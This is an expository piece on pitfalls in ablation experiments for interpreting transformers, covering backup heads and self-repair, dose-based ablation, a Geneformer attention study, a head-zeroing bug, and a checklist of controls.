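The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes the gift-giving sentences that Li and Janson later used to test optimal ablation. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give away a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three "name mover" heads attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed these heads, other heads that normally contribute little to the answer began to copy the name.

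Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well this hides the name movers' role. The intact model's logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than its logit for "John". Removing all three name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

Finding such heads by testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Othello-GPT's 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, and Leela's 360 form 64,620. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of heads S that researchers already suspect, and calculate how much more each other head u matters once S is gone:

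growth(u) = effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u from the intact model

Each effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. Measuring these effects takes only two ablation runs per candidate on each input, plus two runs that all the candidates share.

They also proved that tests on the intact model can't always replace this comparison. In the intact model, a backup head and a useless head can have the same activation and gradient, and zero effect when ablated alone. Any score calculated from those quantities must then be the same for both heads, even though only the backup head matters after S is removed.

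With the three name movers as S, the method ranked the known backup head higher in 94.1% of all pairs of a backup head and another head. Ordinary single-head ablation did so in 60.3% of pairs, and the best score calculated from the intact model did so in 66.5%. The result is partly circular, because researchers had originally identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for changes.

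The control is more convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt performance on the task and changed the model's output. With these sets as S, the method ranked backup heads first only 40% of the time, which is no better than guessing. So removing three other heads of similar importance doesn't expose the backups. They also removed the name movers while holding the heads their method had picked out at their original outputs. The margin fell sharply, so the change in these heads' outputs had protected the answer.

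Game models can have similar arrangements. In Leela, cutting the same link in two heads, L12H12 and L13H3, did much more damage than cutting it in only one.

### How much the later layers make up for

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They did this on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

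When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer that supported the answer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally reduce the answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers who first described backup heads had suggested that they came from dropout, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation.

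Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They compared what a head itself adds to the right token's logit, called its direct effect, with what happens to that logit when the head is removed:

compensation = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit even rose after they removed a head that had been adding to it. Experimenters therefore can't correct for compensation by scaling up every result by a fixed percentage.

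Part of the effect has nothing to do with backup heads. Before a language model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect

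Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.21 (0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21), even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Apart from fixed offsets, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which token has the highest logit.

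Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction heads don't seem to benefit from compensation, though they describe this as anecdotal. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' results, because the induction heads they studied worked in parallel.

### Opposition that was already there

The late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' model behave like head 2 in the opposition example. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensation works this way, with later components opposing an earlier one all the time, so that removing it simply ends the opposition.

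They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact and had the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values and described each value v by a "dose":

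λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal value on the statement, and m is the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner.

With the usual ablation methods, the dose is more or less accidental. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. Replacing the value with 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. Later components then respond to a strong signal for "false", although the experimenter meant only to remove the signal for "true".

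For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a later component to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = E(0) + γλ

A negative γ means the component opposes the neuron. Of the 81 components the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the rule, and all seven slopes were negative.

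A straight line is evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal drops below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other gradual responses. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small also didn't fit, and the four larger models were tested on only one task, with components chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity. The claim that all compensation has this one explanation therefore goes further than the evidence.

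The dispute affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. If later components normally cancel most of what a head writes, the head's net contribution is small. If they are backups that compensate only when the head is removed, the intact model relies on the head and the ablation doesn't show it. Comparing the later components' outputs before and after the ablation helps to distinguish the two cases.

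### A score that may not have been able to fall

A null result can also come from the measurement. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer with 18 layers of 18 heads, trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Some researchers read its attention from one gene to another as a sign that the first gene regulates the second.

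Kendiukhov tested this reading with experiments in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. The attention weights between the silenced gene and the others were used to predict which ones would change. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Averaged over 280 silenced genes, attention in layer 13 scored 0.704. A simple correlation between the genes' activity levels scored 0.703, and ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without considering the silenced gene, scored 0.881. Adding attention to a prediction based on such single-gene statistics didn't improve it. This is good evidence that the attention weights mostly reflect which genes are active together.

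Kendiukhov then disabled parts of the model. The "top" heads in the table are those whose attention best matched a database of known regulatory links.

| Intervention | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Remove the top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Remove the top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Remove the top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| Flatten the top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Flatten the top 10 heads | 0.703 |
| Remove all heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
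| Silence the MLPs in layers 13–15 | 0.704 |
| Silence the MLP in layer 8 | 0.699 |
| Remove 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Ablating the top heads or their patterns left the score unchanged, but so did silencing three whole MLPs. The unchanged score may therefore be weak evidence that the model needs neither the heads nor their patterns, since it is unclear whether any ablation would have changed it.

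The explanation is probably how the score is calculated. It comes from the model's attention weights, not its predictions, and the starting value of 0.704 is the score for layer 13. If the ablation tests also measured the score at layer 13, silencing anything after that layer's attention could not change it. This includes the heads in layer 14 and the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Silencing the MLP in layer 8, which comes earlier, did lower the score.

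The comparison with random heads is also less informative than it looks, because its p-values reflect variation between the 280 silenced genes, not variation in which heads were drawn. Kendiukhov concludes that random heads matter more than the top ones because removing 20 random heads caused a highly significant drop, but removing 50 lowered the score by only 0.0002. A fair comparison would need many random sets of heads.

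Kendiukhov checked that the interventions altered the model's internal activations and output. Flattening the top heads changed the output about 23 times as much as flattening the same number of random heads. This shows that the edits had an effect, but it also suggests that Geneformer's own output depends on these heads more than the score indicates. The score doesn't show whether the change in output was harmful.

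A positive control, which is an intervention that should change the measurement if the experiment works, would help here. For example, flattening every head in layer 13 would give all the genes equal weight, so the score should fall to 0.5. A more demanding control would use a model in which researchers already know which heads carry the regulatory links, and check that removing them lowers the score. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control. Its ablations are therefore weak evidence about whether Geneformer uses its attention patterns, although this does not affect the comparison with simple gene statistics.

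### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang's audit of GPT-2 small began with a bug in existing research code. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs end to end, and the output projection then mixes them. Removing one head means zeroing its section before the mixing. The code zeroed the section afterwards, when each section already contained contributions from every head.

Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the projection outputs h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

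| Edit | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | 1 | −1 |
| Zero the first output after the projection | 0 | 2 |

The wrong edit leaves head 1's contribution in the second output and removes head 2's contribution from the first.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using a copying task in which the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The effects measured by the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. A ranking from the faulty code would therefore give almost no information about the heads, and nothing in its output would look obviously wrong.

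The error is easy to catch with a short automatic test. Huang's code checks that the edit zeroes the chosen head's section and leaves the other sections unchanged, and that the original predictions return when the edit is switched off.

### Accuracy at 0% and 99.5%

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.41, the probability falls to about 29%. The right word can still rank first at that probability, so accuracy may not change.

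The opposite problem arises when the model can't do the task. Huang also tested sums such as 7 + 12, and GPT-2 small got none of them right. No ablation could lower that score, so an experimenter relying on accuracy might conclude that the heads had no effect on arithmetic and were specific to copying. Several interventions on Shen and colleagues' Sudoku networks caused a similar problem by reducing the share of solved puzzles to zero.

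Log-probability can still change in both situations, but it can also change for unimportant reasons, such as the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found. It is therefore best to report it together with accuracy.

### Choosing heads and testing them

Picking the heads with the largest measured effects exaggerates those effects, because some heads rank high partly through random error. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and each measurement had a random error of 0.05, the largest measured effect would still be about 0.13 on average. Huang avoided this bias by choosing the top five heads on 100 copying examples and measuring their effects on another 100.

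Two controls estimated the damage from removing other heads. One drew five heads at random from the whole model, 1,000 times. The other drew replacements from the same layers as the selected heads, in case removing any head from those layers is unusually harmful. The table gives the average drop in log-probability from removing one head.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
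| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets of heads and none of the same-layer sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. So the effect is real, much larger than that of a typical head, and not explained by the heads' layers.

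The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. In GPT-2 small, removing one of them also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 on average. The remaining difference of 0.139 was only marginally larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a single larger run with 500 examples per task, in which the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the selected heads passed this test (p = 0.001), so the same procedure can give different results even in closely related models.

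Arithmetic is also an awkward control task because GPT-2 small can't do it. If an ablation lowers the probability of a correct sum from one tiny value to another, the model may only have become slightly worse at producing numbers. A better control would be a task that doesn't involve repeated words and that the model does about as well as copying.

Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured damage may come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training, or from removing a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages would test both possibilities.

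### Important for copying, but not induction heads

The copying task is a standard example of what induction heads do. Huang's selected heads are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0, where L0 is the first layer. The induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the same model, such as L5H5 and L6H9, are all in L5 and L6, so none of them is on Huang's list.

The three heads in L0 can't be induction heads, because L0 is the first layer and no earlier head could supply information about which word came before which. One of them, L0H10, appears in Wang and colleagues' circuit as a "duplicate token" head, which detects that a word has occurred before and so could help with copying. Heads in the first layer also supply information to every later layer, so removing one may disrupt many tasks, which would fit the damage to arithmetic.

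Redundancy could explain why the induction heads are missing from the list. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the model's weights to work out which heads could pass information to each other, then grouped the heads into communities accordingly. One community contained all five induction heads that Wang counted and two of the three name movers. Removing the whole community reduced the model's ability to copy from the context by 94.7%. The community also contained other heads, so the induction heads may not account for all of that loss.

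If several induction heads do the same job, removing one may do less damage than removing a first-layer head that all of them depend on. Single ablations then rank components without substitutes higher, whatever their role in the task. Huang avoids calling the selected heads "induction heads", but a reader who saw only the task and the size of the effects might easily call them that.

### Checks and the errors they catch

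Each check in this table catches one way in which an ablation can mislead.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Edit each head before the output projection, and confirm that the other heads' results stay the same | Removing a mixture of all the heads |
| Run an intervention that should change the measurement | A measurement that can't respond |
| Report log-probability or log-odds as well as accuracy | Changes hidden near 0% or 100% |
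| Choose heads on one set of examples and test them on another | Effects exaggerated by selection |
| Compare with many random sets of heads from the same layers | Damage that any head there would cause |
| Use a control task that the intact model can do | General damage mistaken for a specific role |
| Remove suspected substitutes together, and compare with removing equally important unrelated heads | Redundancy and compensation |
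| Repeat the test with a different replacement value | Damage caused by an unfamiliar state |

Tests of attention patterns need the same precautions as tests of whole heads. Later heads can compensate for a flattened pattern, as they can for a missing head. A comparison between masks also needs a control that masks the same number of random positions, as in the Sudoku and maze experiments.

Which checks matter most depends on the result. If flattening a head has no effect, the experimenter should first confirm that the model's score can drop at all. In an Othello model, blocking all attention to earlier moves could serve as this positive control, since the model can't work out the board from the latest move alone. The experimenter should then flatten the head together with its likely substitutes. For a head that attends to every second move, those would include other heads in its layer with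 the same pattern. If flattening the head does cause damage, the experimenter should next flatten other heads in the same layer for comparison. Their patterns should be equally sharp, because flattening an even pattern changes almost nothing.
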